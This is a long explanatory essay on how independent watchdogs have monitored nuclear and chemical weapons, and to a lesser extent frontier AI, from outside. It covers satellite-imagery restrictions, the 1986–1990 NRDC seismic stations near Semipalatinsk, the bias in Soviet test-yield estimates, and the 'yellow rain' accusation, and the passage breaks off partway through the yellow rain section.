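# How independent watchdogs have affected dangerous technologies without inside access

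## Outside watchdogs, their evidence, and how their effect is judged

An outside watchdog is a group that checks a dangerous technology and is independent of both its developers and governments. University teams, charities, newsrooms and hobbyists have done this work on nuclear and chemical weapons for decades, and more recently on frontier AI, the most capable AI models. Most of them cannot enter a site, demand a document or question an employee, so they rely on evidence available from outside, such as ground tremors, satellite photographs, fragments of munitions and products that anyone can buy.

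In *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy* (Defense One, 2019), the political scientist Amy Zegart counted 17 major groups or players tracking illicit nuclear activity around the world. Her examples range from a Stanford team under Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, to a coin dealer in Tennessee who mapped North Korea from his home. Some have political aims. An exiled opposition movement also counts as an outside watchdog, and a group can be independent of every government and still badly want a particular answer.

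Unlike all of these, an official inspectorate has a legal mandate. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material for its member states, enter plants because governments have agreed to admit them. An intelligence agency works in secret for one government, with sensors no charity could afford, and usually cannot show the public its evidence. Zegart sees a drawback in this secrecy, because the more tightly an agency classifies a finding, the fewer people can test it. Outsiders' findings can pass freely between agencies and across borders, but so can their mistakes, which intelligence officers then have to spend time refuting. A whistleblower starts on the inside and carries evidence out, often at personal risk. A watchdog may publish or check that evidence but has no inside position. Some people move between these roles, and one of the analysts who works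 with Hecker's team used to be an American weapons inspector.

Nine cases show what such groups have done. Six come from arms control: American seismologists at the Soviet nuclear test site, the "yellow rain" accusation, treaty-checking by VERTIC and the Landmine Monitor, satellite images of Iran's Natanz and Arak sites, estimates of China's nuclear forces, and the reconstruction of chemical attacks in Iraqi Kurdistan and Syria. The other three concern AI: tests of publicly available models, the tracking of data centres and companies' safety promises, and evaluators who work inside AI companies.

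### Who controls the evidence

*Independent access* means evidence that the watched party cannot withhold. For example, outside experts used commercial satellite images to track the building of a new reactor at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex, and North Korea could not keep the satellites from passing overhead. *Granted access* means evidence that the watched party chooses to provide and can withdraw, as when a state lets foreign inspectors into a missile base and later bars them.

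Outside watchdogs can rarely observe a hidden activity directly, so they look for a *signature*, an observable feature that points to it. For example, a plant that enriches uranium needs ventilation and an electrical substation to power its centrifuges, and an analyst can look for both from above. Many buildings with other uses also have ventilation, so the inference can be wrong. *Ground truth* is later, more direct evidence used to check the inference. For instance, outside teams worked out where North Korea had held its first two nuclear tests, and the North Koreans confirmed the locations years later.

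*National technical means* are a state's own satellites, sensors and other equipment for monitoring other states. They include the classified satellites of the US National Reconnaissance Office, which Richelson (2012) distinguishes from commercial ones in *Commercial Satellite Imagery and National Security*. A state with good national technical means may know about a hidden plant long before any outsider does, and keep quiet about it.

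*Verification* means checking whether a party keeps to an agreement or whether its stated claim is true. In 2016, for example, outside experts showed that Kim Jong Un's claim of a successful submarine-launched missile test was false. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), covers three purposes of verification: detecting violations, deterring them, and letting a party demonstrate its compliance. It lists non-governmental organisations among the groups that carry out verification, alongside official bodies and industry.

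*Attribution* means establishing who carried out an act, not just that it happened. The accused often holds the information needed to confirm it. When a missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 and killed about 175 people, it was clear that the school had been hit, but investigators had to study satellite images and videos to work out whose missile it was. Several newsrooms concluded that it was probably American. By early April, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), numerous outlets had reported that a US military inquiry agreed. The US secretary of war was still telling Congress that the matter was under investigation.

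### Access, funding and credibility

Three conditions recur in every case: what evidence the group could get, who paid for the work, and why anyone believed the result.

Watchdogs without inside access can still lose the evidence they rely on. Zegart describes how David Schmerler, an analyst at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, measured North Korea's first nuclear device by using other objects in an official photograph as a scale. The next North Korean photograph of a warhead showed it in an otherwise empty room. Zegart does not claim that his work caused the change, but the case illustrates a standing problem. Watchdogs must explain their methods so that strangers can check them, and this also shows the other side what to hide.

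Funding matters because the work earns little and funders have their own interests. Private foundations have paid for much of the work. VERTIC, a London group that studies treaty verification, named the MacArthur Foundation, the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust and the Ford Foundation as its funders in its *Verification Yearbook 2002*. If a watchdog buys its pictures from a company whose largest customer is a defence ministry, that ministry has influence over the watchdog even without funding it directly.

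Credibility is the hardest of the three to pin down. A group may get it from its members' careers, earn it through a record of correct calls, or publish enough for others to repeat the analysis, so that it isn't needed. Amateurs have reason to prefer publishing. People have publicly mistaken a livestock pen for an Indian nuclear test site and the round foundation of a hotel for the start of a nuclear plant. Ann Florini and Yahya Dehqanzada warned in *Commercial Satellite Imagery Comes of Age* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999) that junior imagery analysts "are wrong far more often than they are right".

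### Four questions about effect

Judging whether a watchdog had an effect requires knowing whether its finding was correct, whether governments already knew it, whether a decision changed, and whether that decision would have changed anyway. It is easy to show that the watchdog published something and that newspapers covered it, but that alone doesn't establish an effect.

In 2015, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group hoping to derail the nuclear agreement then under negotiation, announced that the company Maritan was hiding a nuclear facility under its Tehran office. Within a week, Jeffrey Lewis and his team at the James Martin Center had debunked the claim. According to Zegart, they found no construction at the office in satellite images from the relevant period, and none of the ventilation or substations that mark Iran's known enrichment sites. Their 3-D model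 showed that the space was too small for the machinery. The opposition group had offered a photograph of a lead door as proof of radioactive material, but the team traced it to a commercial Iranian website. They also used social media and a location app to find someone who had been inside. He told them that Maritan, which made secure documents such as identity cards, regularly brought foreign contractors to the office.

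The finding was almost certainly right, since several unrelated kinds of evidence agreed. It is unclear whether it was new to governments. American intelligence may have dismissed the basement story on the first day and kept silent. No decision visibly changed. That July the negotiators concluded the agreement they had been working toward, and they would probably have done so without Lewis, because their governments had their own information about Iran. A good debunking prevents things, and it is very hard to prove that a particular report prevented an event.

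Evidence can affect officials when it is published even if they already knew it. In spring 2026, *Washington Post* reporters counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment that had been damaged or destroyed at 15 US military sites during the war with Iran, far more than officials had acknowledged. The Pentagon must already have known about the damage, but now the public knew too. A government that has been trying to control what the public knows may react more sharply to that than to learning something new itself.

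Watchdog groups' own accounts are weakest on what would have happened without them. A participant may remember briefing a receptive minister but not know that the minister had also received an intelligence report and a call from an allied ambassador. Her organisation also has a reason to overstate its influence, because it must persuade a foundation to renew its grant. Officials tend to understate that influence, since few like to say that a charity changed their minds.

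Historians have met this difficulty with the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) distinguish direct influence on state policy from indirect influence on the climate of opinion in which governments make it. They judge that Pugwash arguably had indirect influence and may have had direct influence. They cite messages from heads of state, acknowledgments from Henry Kissinger and Mikhail Gorbachev, and a Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 as signs that it mattered. These are good evidence of esteem but weaker evidence of effect, because a statesman can sincerely praise a group and still have done exactly what he would have done without it.

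Kraft and colleagues also explain why better evidence is scarce. Many of the relevant records remain classified, Pugwash worked through informal conversations, and people in the movement or close to it wrote several of the existing accounts. They single out a study by an outsider, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who examined Pugwash's part in preparing the 1972 treaty on missile defences and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He did this by looking at how power worked inside the Soviet Union. That is the right place to look, because the best check on a claim of influence is a record made by the people who took the decision, preferably before anyone had a reason to assign credit.

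### How commercial satellite images made new watchdogs

Sometimes a new kind of evidence appears first and watchdogs organize around it later. The clearest example is photography from space. The United States got its first pictures from a spy satellite in 1960, and for years only governments could use such images. Anyone could buy pictures from NASA's Landsat, launched in 1972, but their resolution, the size of the smallest object a sensor can distinguish on the ground, was only 80 metres. To keep civilian images coarse, the US government limited civilian satellites to a resolution of 33 feet (10 metres) or worse.

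Foreign sellers undid this policy. France launched its SPOT satellite in 1986 and sold images with a resolution of 10 metres, sharp enough for outsiders to identify missile sites in Saudi Arabia. The Soviet Union then began selling pictures from its military satellites, some with a resolution of about 20 feet. American limits now mostly held back American companies. A 1992 law required private operators to obtain licences, and the first company received one in 1993. In March 1994 President Clinton signed a directive, PDD-23, that opened the way to selling much sharper images abroad.

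As far as their public case shows, the officials who made modern satellite watchdogs possible had commercial reasons and were trying to outcompete France. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1994) cited jobs and a world market worth nearly $400 million, which the administration expected to pass $2 billion by the turn of the century. It listed likely customers, including farmers, miners, oil companies, tax authorities, environmentalists and news organisations, but did not mention arms control groups.

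The licence conditions in *Foreign Access To Remote Sensing Space Capabilities*, the White House fact sheet on the directive, still let the secretary of commerce order a satellite company to limit what it collected or distributed whenever national security, international obligations or foreign policy might suffer. The industry calls this "shutter control". A separate rule barred American companies from selling images of Israel more detailed than those routinely available from other commercial sources.

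In September 1999 the Colorado company Space Imaging launched the IKONOS satellite, whose pictures had a resolution of about 2.7 feet, roughly enough for an analyst to tell a truck from a tank. VERTIC and the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, had already published work using cruder images, and Florini and Dehqanzada predicted that one-metre pictures would shift power towards groups outside government. By 2012 Richelson had listed non-governmental studies of North Korean prison camps, atrocities in Sudan, and nuclear activities in Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Syria. American officials had anticipated some of this in 1996, when the US arms control agency circulated a note on what would follow if open sources supported the American position on an arms control question, refuted it, or left the question undecided.

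The government has never formally invoked the directive's shutter control, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). Instead, in October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, it bought all of the IKONOS satellite's capacity over the country so that nobody could release the pictures without its approval. A 2020 revision of the rules made formal orders even harder to issue by requiring that any limit apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary".

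In the first days of the 2026 war with Iran, reporters used images from Planet Labs, a San Francisco company that photographs most of the Earth's land once a day, to document American losses and the destroyed school in Minab. On 6 March Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf by four days. On 11 March it increased the delay to fourteen days and extended it to images of Iran. On 4 April, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters, Planet announced that it would withhold images of the region indefinitely because the US government had asked all providers to do so. Its competitor Vantor also restricted access but attributed this to its own policies. No one had ordered the companies to restrict images, but both sell a great deal to the US government.

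The stated worry was that Iran would use the images to target American troops. That is a real risk in principle, but Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company, and Iran had other suppliers. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center, accepted the case for a delay but argued that two weeks would be enough to address the targeting risk. He guessed that the hold was indefinite because of embarrassment.

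Florini and Dehqanzada had argued in 1999 that shutter control would achieve little because customers could buy elsewhere, and in 2026 many did. Investigators turned to the European Union's Copernicus satellites, to Airbus at a few hundred dollars an image, and to free radar data. The *Post* reporters counted damaged structures by laying images released by Iran over older Planet pictures. But the substitutes were less detailed, more expensive or supplied by a party to the war, and none replaced Planet's daily coverage. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, said the loss affected the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when the facts are still in dispute.

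Planet began to restore its service in the summer, as SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July, but access was still only partial by November. North Korea cannot stop an American company from photographing Yongbyon, but when outsiders used the same satellites to examine US conduct, the US government could stop the sale of the pictures with an informal request. Anyone using the pictures to watch Washington had therefore always had something closer to granted access than to independent access. According to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), the House Intelligence Committee has since asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate the satellite companies that work with the government.

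## American seismologists at the Soviet nuclear test site, 1986–1990

In July 1986 a team of American seismologists began recording ground tremors in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the Soviet Union's main nuclear test site. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had sent them under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The US government did not sponsor the work, and some of its officials tried to obstruct it.

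The dispute behind the project began in 1974, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It limited underground tests to a yield (explosive energy) of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not ratify the treaty, but both countries said they were complying. Throughout the 1980s American administrations accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, and opponents of a complete test ban argued that nobody could verify one. On 6 August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, and officials suggested that the Soviets might be cheating with small tests in Kazakhstan.

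### How the agreement came about

Two physicists separately had the idea of a non-governmental laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. As von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) recall in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy and an adviser to Gorbachev, proposed at a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985 that people worried about nuclear war pay for such a laboratory. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who chaired the Federation of American Scientists, offered to look for partners.

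Thomas Cochran of the NRDC had been trying to count secret American tests, and realised that seismic stations just outside the Nevada Test Site would reveal them. He says in Columbia University's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026) that he expected no one to fund such a one-sided project, until a colleague suggested monitoring both countries. In January 1986 he drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev asking for permission. A Soviet diplomat in Washington insisted that the letters also call on Reagan to join the moratorium, so the offer was no longer neutral.

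In May 1986 three candidates for the monitoring job went to a workshop in Moscow. *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019) explains why two of them dropped out. Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international group of legislators, could not monitor a moratorium that the United States had not joined. Jack Evernden, a seismologist at the US Geological Survey, could not take part because the administration would not let his agency do so. The third candidate, the NRDC, had no seismologists, but it had brought its board chairman, Adrian DeWind, who could sign an agreement for it. On 28 May DeWind and Velikhov agreed to set up three stations around the main test site in each country.

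Neither man had clear official backing. DeWind and Cochran had briefed Deputy Secretary of State John Whitehead, whose written reply neither endorsed nor opposed the trip. Velikhov signed before he had all the permissions he needed and, according to Cochran, never got them. When the Americans reached Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment, officials told them they could not go on to the test site. Cochran resolved this by signing a memorandum stating that recording nuclear weapons tests was "not necessary" to the research.

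Politburo hardliners then objected to letting foreigners in. Velikhov later told von Hippel that he had replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there," when Gorbachev suggested dropping the project. Velikhov is the only source for this story, and it flatters him, though the dates are consistent with it.

Private foundations funded the project. Cochran remembers leaving a funders' meeting in New York with half a million dollars from each of three foundations, while von Hippel puts the early total at $1 million. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) estimated the first year's cost at $2.4 million and called the project the largest the group had undertaken.

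The NRDC needed outside scientists to give it credibility. Cochran believed that nobody would listen to an environmentalist about nuclear weapons, so he had spent part of the early 1980s co-writing a reference book on the American arsenal. For the seismology, he recruited Charles Archambeau of the University of Colorado, a specialist in detecting nuclear tests, and the NRDC hired the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California to install and run the stations.

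### Three stations, and who could switch them off

The stations stood at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, in a triangle around the test site near the city of Semipalatinsk. The Americans could not enter the site. They started with portable instruments on the surface and in 1987 replaced them with more sensitive ones at the bottom of boreholes about 100 metres deep, where there is less background noise.

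These instruments recorded higher frequencies than seismologists normally use to study earthquakes. An explosion gives off relatively more high-frequency energy than an earthquake does, so these recordings can help reveal a test hidden behind an earthquake, one of the ways of cheating that opponents of a test ban had raised. In July 1986 von Hippel showed Gorbachev a Norwegian record from 1979. At low frequencies, the waves from a distant earthquake hid all other signals, but a half-kiloton Soviet test in Kazakhstan stood out clearly between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz.

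Setting up the matching stations in Nevada was harder. The administration would grant Soviet seismologists visas to visit the proposed locations only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred method of measuring yields. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, criticised the project in public, and Cochran blames him for that condition. Paine, then a congressional aide, remembers in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that Perle angrily asked how American scientists could be running around the Soviet Union without his knowledge.

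A Soviet team came to the United States in November 1986, but the State Department barred it from Nevada. According to Amramina and Pilipenko's Russian-language history, *The Soviet–American Project for Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests* (2018), the team had to choose the station sites without seeing them. The Nevada stations began operating in early 1988.

The American seismologists worked in Kazakhstan by Soviet permission, which was suspended for a few days in February 1987. After an American nuclear test that month, Gorbachev said he was no longer bound by the testing moratorium. The Soviets then ordered the team to turn off its instruments for at least three days, according to the Associated Press report *Soviets to resume N-testing* (The Press, 1987). The scientists, whom their own government did not sponsor, depended on a rival state that could change the terms of their access at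 any time. Some outside evaluators now depend on AI companies in much the same way.

Seismic stations abroad, such as those in Norway, readily detected large Soviet tests without Soviet cooperation. The stations in Kazakhstan could also detect very small explosions and gave seismologists direct knowledge of the local rock. They started recording eleven months after Soviet testing had stopped, so they could check the moratorium only for the period when they were running. Their first seismograms showed earthquakes and no tests.

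### Why Soviet tests looked too large

Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain how the United States came to accuse the Soviet Union of breaking the 150-kiloton limit. Seismologists estimate a yield in two steps. They first work out a magnitude from the P wave, a compression wave that travels through the Earth and is usually the first to arrive. They take its largest amplitude in the first few seconds, divide by the duration of one cycle, take the logarithm and add a correction for distance, then average the results from many stations. The second step is to convert the magnitude into a yield with a formula fitted to past explosions:

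M = A + B log q + bias correction

Here M is the magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants. The United States fitted its formula to its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, and kept its values of A and B secret.

Explosions in Nevada were a poor standard for measuring explosions in Kazakhstan. The upper mantle under the Nevada Test Site is unusually hot, and hot rock absorbs more of a seismic wave's energy. The Saharan site has similar rock, unlike the Soviet sites. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore produces a larger magnitude than an identical one in Nevada, and the bias correction has to account for the difference.

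Suppose the true bias is b and an analyst leaves it out. Solving the formula for the yield then gives:

apparent yield = true yield × 10^(b/B)

A fixed error in the magnitude thus multiplies every yield by the same factor. American scientists had seen such an error in 1965, when the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion called Longshot on an Alaskan island. The Nevada-based formula gave 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the actual yield. With the same error, a legal 150-kiloton test would appear to be a violation of about 560 kilotons.

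Longshot proves that a bias existed, but its factor does not apply to Kazakhstan, where the rock is different. Amramina and Pilipenko report that, at equal distances, explosions near Semipalatinsk should produce more than twice the amplitude of equal explosions in Nevada. Doubling the amplitude adds about 0.3 to the magnitude. If B were 1, a 150-kiloton test would then appear to be 300 kilotons, and a smaller B would make the estimate even higher.

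When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above it. Its scientific review panel agreed unanimously in 1977 that the formula needed a bias correction. But the panel chose a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. Because the formula is logarithmic, halving the bias term reduces the error factor only to its square root. With Longshot's factor, a legal 150-kiloton test would still read as about 290 kilotons. Such caution reduces the risk of missing a violation but makes false accusations very likely when a country tests close to the limit.

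A second dispute concerned random error. The official uncertainty was a "factor of two", meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore be 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test has less than a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or below and a similar chance of being measured above 600, and that a country that cheats cannot control the direction of the error.

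Random error also shrinks when seismologists combine independent kinds of measurement. If each of Z methods has an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is K^(1/√Z), so three methods that each have a factor of two give about 1.5. Two of the waves useful for these additional measurements are weak and often fade before they reach foreign stations, which was a good reason to want instruments inside the Soviet Union.

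The treaty already contained a remedy for the bias. Its original protocol required each country to hand over the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area, but only on ratification. Senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields, and without ratification the United States did not get the data that would have improved the measurements. The two countries finally exchanged the data in June 1988.

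By then the technical case against the accusation of Soviet cheating was strong. Evernden, whose agency had kept him out of the monitoring project, published part of it. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) blamed the accusation on a failure to allow for geological differences between the test sites. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the Soviet yields consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. A few estimates exceeded the limit, but no more than random scatter would explain. Soviet readers could not follow the argument, because censors were cutting articles about the alleged violations out of Western journals, even articles that defended the Soviet Union.

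### The 1987 explosions and the rival method

In September 1987 the American and Soviet seismologists set off three buried chemical explosions in eastern Kazakhstan, of 10, 20 and 10 tons. Ten tons is one fifteen-thousandth of the treaty limit. In *High-frequency seismic observations in eastern Kazakhstan, USSR*, Given, Tarasov and colleagues (1990) analysed recordings from instruments 156 to 637 kilometres away. Amramina and Pilipenko conclude from this work that three stations 200 to 300 kilometres from a test site can reliably detect explosions of about 10 tons, and that Soviet seismologists could locate explosions to within 3 to 5 kilometres.

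They also describe how the recording pen began to move two minutes before one planned explosion, and many of those present thought that someone had fired early. A seismologist from the University of California, San Diego, recognised the trace at once as a distant earthquake. The explosion went off on schedule, and its wave arrived about 25 seconds later.

These conditions were favourable because everyone knew where and when to look. A country that wanted to cheat could try to muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban claimed that this could weaken the signal 300-fold. An American experiment in a Mississippi salt formation in 1966 weakened it only about 60-fold, and a Soviet one in 1976 about 30-fold. A one-kiloton test muffled 60-fold would look roughly like a 17-ton explosion, which the Kazakh stations could still have detected at Semipalatinsk. But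 three stations could not monitor the whole Soviet Union, and verifying a complete ban would have required a much larger network.

Seismologists who took part told Amramina and Pilipenko that they had known most of the results beforehand, including the difference between the rocks. The project added a public demonstration, with members of Congress watching.

The administration put its effort into CORRTEX instead. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. Under the right conditions, the estimate can be accurate to about 30 percent. But the method requires advance notice and a hole near the bomb, so it cannot detect a secret test.

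In 1988 the two governments ran a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's site. Press reports put the CORRTEX readings for the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency said distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons. American officials reasonably said the test had been within the limit, but they had been much less willing to allow for measurement error when the tests were Soviet.

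### What happened in Washington

The project affected Congress almost immediately. Paine put up a display in the lobby that House members passed through on their way to vote, and Representative Edward Markey held up the first seismogram on the House floor. On 8 August 1986, a month after the Americans had started recording, the House voted to cut off funds for all but the smallest nuclear tests, those of one kiloton or less, for one year starting in January 1987. According to the Natural Resources Defense Council, this was the first binding moratorium on testing the House had passed.

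House and Senate negotiators removed the measure that autumn, days before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland. Paine tried for the next two years to get a similar one through the Senate but failed. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install twelve stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the plan while an official was complaining to senators that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet tests.

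The stations outlasted the House measure. According to Cochran's (1990) Senate submission, *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, the NRDC and the Academy began moving the original three stations and adding others in 1988 under a second agreement. That same year, the US Geological Survey and IRIS, a consortium of American universities, took over the American side with government money.

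When the two governments rewrote the protocol to the threshold treaty, they gave seismic measurements equal weight with CORRTEX-type measurements. They also named three Soviet seismic stations for the United States to use, two of which, Arti and Obninsk, had been part of the relocated NRDC network. The inclusion of those two stations is the project's most concrete effect, because anyone can check it in an official document. By the time the Senate approved ratification on 25 September 1990, the treaty mattered less because missiles had become more accurate and weapon designers needed fewer high-yield tests.

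In October 1992 President Bush signed a law that halted American tests until July 1993, allowed at most fifteen more, and ended testing in 1996 unless another country was still testing. The Clinton administration decided not to carry out any of the fifteen. Von Hippel and his co-authors trace the law to the House vote of 1986.

Between 1986 and 1992, the Soviet Union collapsed, France suspended its nuclear tests, and the Semipalatinsk site closed after a Kazakh protest movement formed in response to two radioactive leaks in February 1989. Russia had not tested since 1990. The project may have kept Congress interested in a moratorium, but it's hard to credit it with more than a small part of the 1992 result.

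### Was verification the real obstacle?

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to go on testing new weapons and used doubts about verification to avoid saying so. Their best evidence comes from Frank Gaffney, an opponent of the test ban who had been a senior Pentagon official for nuclear arms control. In 1988, soon after leaving that job, he wrote that the more time the two sides wasted on irrelevant monitoring methods, "the easier it will be to stave off demands" for a complete ban.

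Neither author was neutral. Paine had worked on the House measure and was by then at the NRDC, and van der Vink worked for IRIS, which had inherited the stations. But their argument is more credible for making the project look less important, since people who had spent years proving that verification was possible had little reason to conclude that the proof was irrelevant.

They are probably right about the White House. More seismic data did not change its position, and it turned down chances to collect them. They are less convincing about Congress, where some members had real doubts about measuring Soviet tests. Others, including the moderate Democrat Les Aspin, according to the NRDC, saw the stations as a sign that Soviet secrecy was easing. The seismologists could not change the president's wish to test, but they made it harder for him to persuade Congress that verification was his reason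 for testing.

Other accounts give the scientists too much credit. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* says that Cochran, Velikhov and their colleagues broke the deadlock over the treaty by proposing the joint experiment of 1988. According to the NRDC's own report of November 1986, Reagan invited the Soviets in April of that year to watch an American test and a CORRTEX demonstration, before the NRDC had an agreement. Paine believes that the administration used the joint experiment to take the initiative back from the private scientists. If he is right, the scientists did influence events, but partly by provoking their opponents into offering an alternative.

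Gorbachev had stopped testing nine months before the NRDC signed any agreement, and foreign witnesses who could confirm the halt were useful to him. There would have been no stations without his policy, though the outsiders may have helped to shape it. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, concludes that an international community of disarmament advocates had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing in the 1980s. After 1989, as the Soviet system opened up, the advocates could campaign more freely but achieved less.

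In 1986, the American seismologists needed support from Velikhov in Moscow, who could reach Gorbachev, and from both houses of Congress and the president in Washington. They probably had the most influence on how much the Soviet Union opened to foreigners. They did not keep Gorbachev from resuming nuclear tests in February 1987, with the American instruments turned off.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar and the Black Sea experiment

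Velikhov and the NRDC later arranged other visits. In 1987 they took three members of Congress, along with staff and journalists, to a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country and face outwards, and this one stood far inland. The US government had said the radar broke the treaty, and the Pentagon suspected it was meant to direct missile defences in a nuclear war.

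The visitors found that the radar was a violation, as the US government had said, but that the Pentagon was probably wrong about its purpose. They measured the spacing of the receivers, which showed that the radar's wavelength was too long for directing missile defences, and the building had no protection against nearby nuclear explosions. When he got home, Paine briefed CIA analysts who, he told Columbia University, had studied such places from above for decades but had never been inside one. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the Soviet government began to tear the radar down. American officials had been pressing the complaint anyway, so the visit at most contributed to this outcome.

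The Black Sea experiment dealt with nuclear-armed cruise missiles on ships, which the Soviets wanted a treaty to limit. American negotiators said that no one could tell a nuclear missile from a conventional one without intrusive inspection. On 5 July 1989 the Soviet navy lent the cruiser *Slava* for a day, with a nuclear warhead on board. *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) notes that the navy did this despite the objections of Yuli Khariton, a founder of the Soviet bomb programme.

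American and Soviet physicists measured the warhead's gamma rays from beside the launcher, and a Soviet helicopter carrying a neutron detector detected the warhead from up to 70 metres away. A Soviet colleague had told Velikhov that he could detect warheads from a mile away. Cochran knew this was impossible and had suggested the experiment partly to prove it.

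## The "yellow rain" accusation and the scientists who tested it

Five years before the seismologists went to Kazakhstan, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking two other arms control agreements. The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans chemical and biological warfare, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans producing toxins as weapons or passing them to others. In a speech in West Berlin on 13 September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced "physical evidence" that Soviet allies were using poisons made by fungi against people in Laos and Cambodia.

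Most of the alleged victims were Hmong, a people of the Laotian highlands. The CIA had recruited many of them to fight communist forces during the Vietnam War, and after the communists won in 1975, they attacked Hmong villages. Tens of thousands of Hmong fled to camps in Thailand. Other reports came from Cambodia, mainly from soldiers of the Khmer Rouge, the regime that Vietnam had just overthrown. *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) puts the death toll from the alleged attacks in Laos at 6,500 or more by the end of 1981.

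*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) examines the three main kinds of evidence for the accusation. Refugees described aircraft spraying a yellow liquid that fell like rain and made people vomit, bleed and blister. They also handed in leaves and bark with yellow spots a few millimetres wide. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported trichothecenes, toxins from moulds that grow on grain, in samples from the alleged attacks. No Western observer had seen an attack in either country.

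When Haig spoke, his only physical evidence was one laboratory result. In *Yellow Rain*, Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987) reconstructed its history from declassified memoranda. In March 1981 a Thai officer had given the American embassy leaves and stems from a part of Cambodia where Khmer Rouge soldiers had fallen ill. The soldiers had seen no spraying or gas shells. An American doctor who examined patients there blamed chronic malaria, other natural diseases and possibly battle fatigue. That July Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in Army medical intelligence, noticed that the refugees' symptoms resembled trichothecene poisoning, and part of the plant sample went to a laboratory in Minnesota, where it tested positive for trichothecenes.

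Watson and her colleagues thought it "ill-advised" to publish the result before anyone had repeated it. On 3 September Richard Burt, a senior State Department official, advised Haig to keep it from the press for now, but his aim was "securing the maximum impact from this issue". Haig announced it ten days later.

### What the yellow spots were

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, put some yellow rain under an ordinary microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. American government laboratories had been testing it since 1979 without identifying its main ingredient. Scientists in several countries examined at least 100 samples, and every one was mainly pollen.

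American officials now had to explain why a weapon would contain pollen. At a press briefing in November 1982, Watson suggested the pollen helped the toxin get into the lungs, because the spots would dry into a fine dust that people would inhale. She called the combination a "very clever, clever mixture". The actual spots, however, showed no tendency to turn into dust.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, began to doubt the official explanation when he read the transcripts of these briefings. He was well placed to question it. The introduction to *The Search for Yellow Rain*, an interview with him, describes him as a pioneer of molecular genetics, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and a consultant to the US arms control agency. A newspaper report of the time, *Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces*, says that he had advised four earlier administrations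 but that Reagan's did not consult him.

Government scientists in Australia and Canada gave Meselson samples, and he took them to Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution. The US Army also brought her some. Under an electron microscope she found pollen from plant families common in Southeast Asia, which was unexpected in a product of a Soviet factory. She also found that no two spots had the same mixture of pollen, even on the same leaf, though drops from one spray tank should have been alike.

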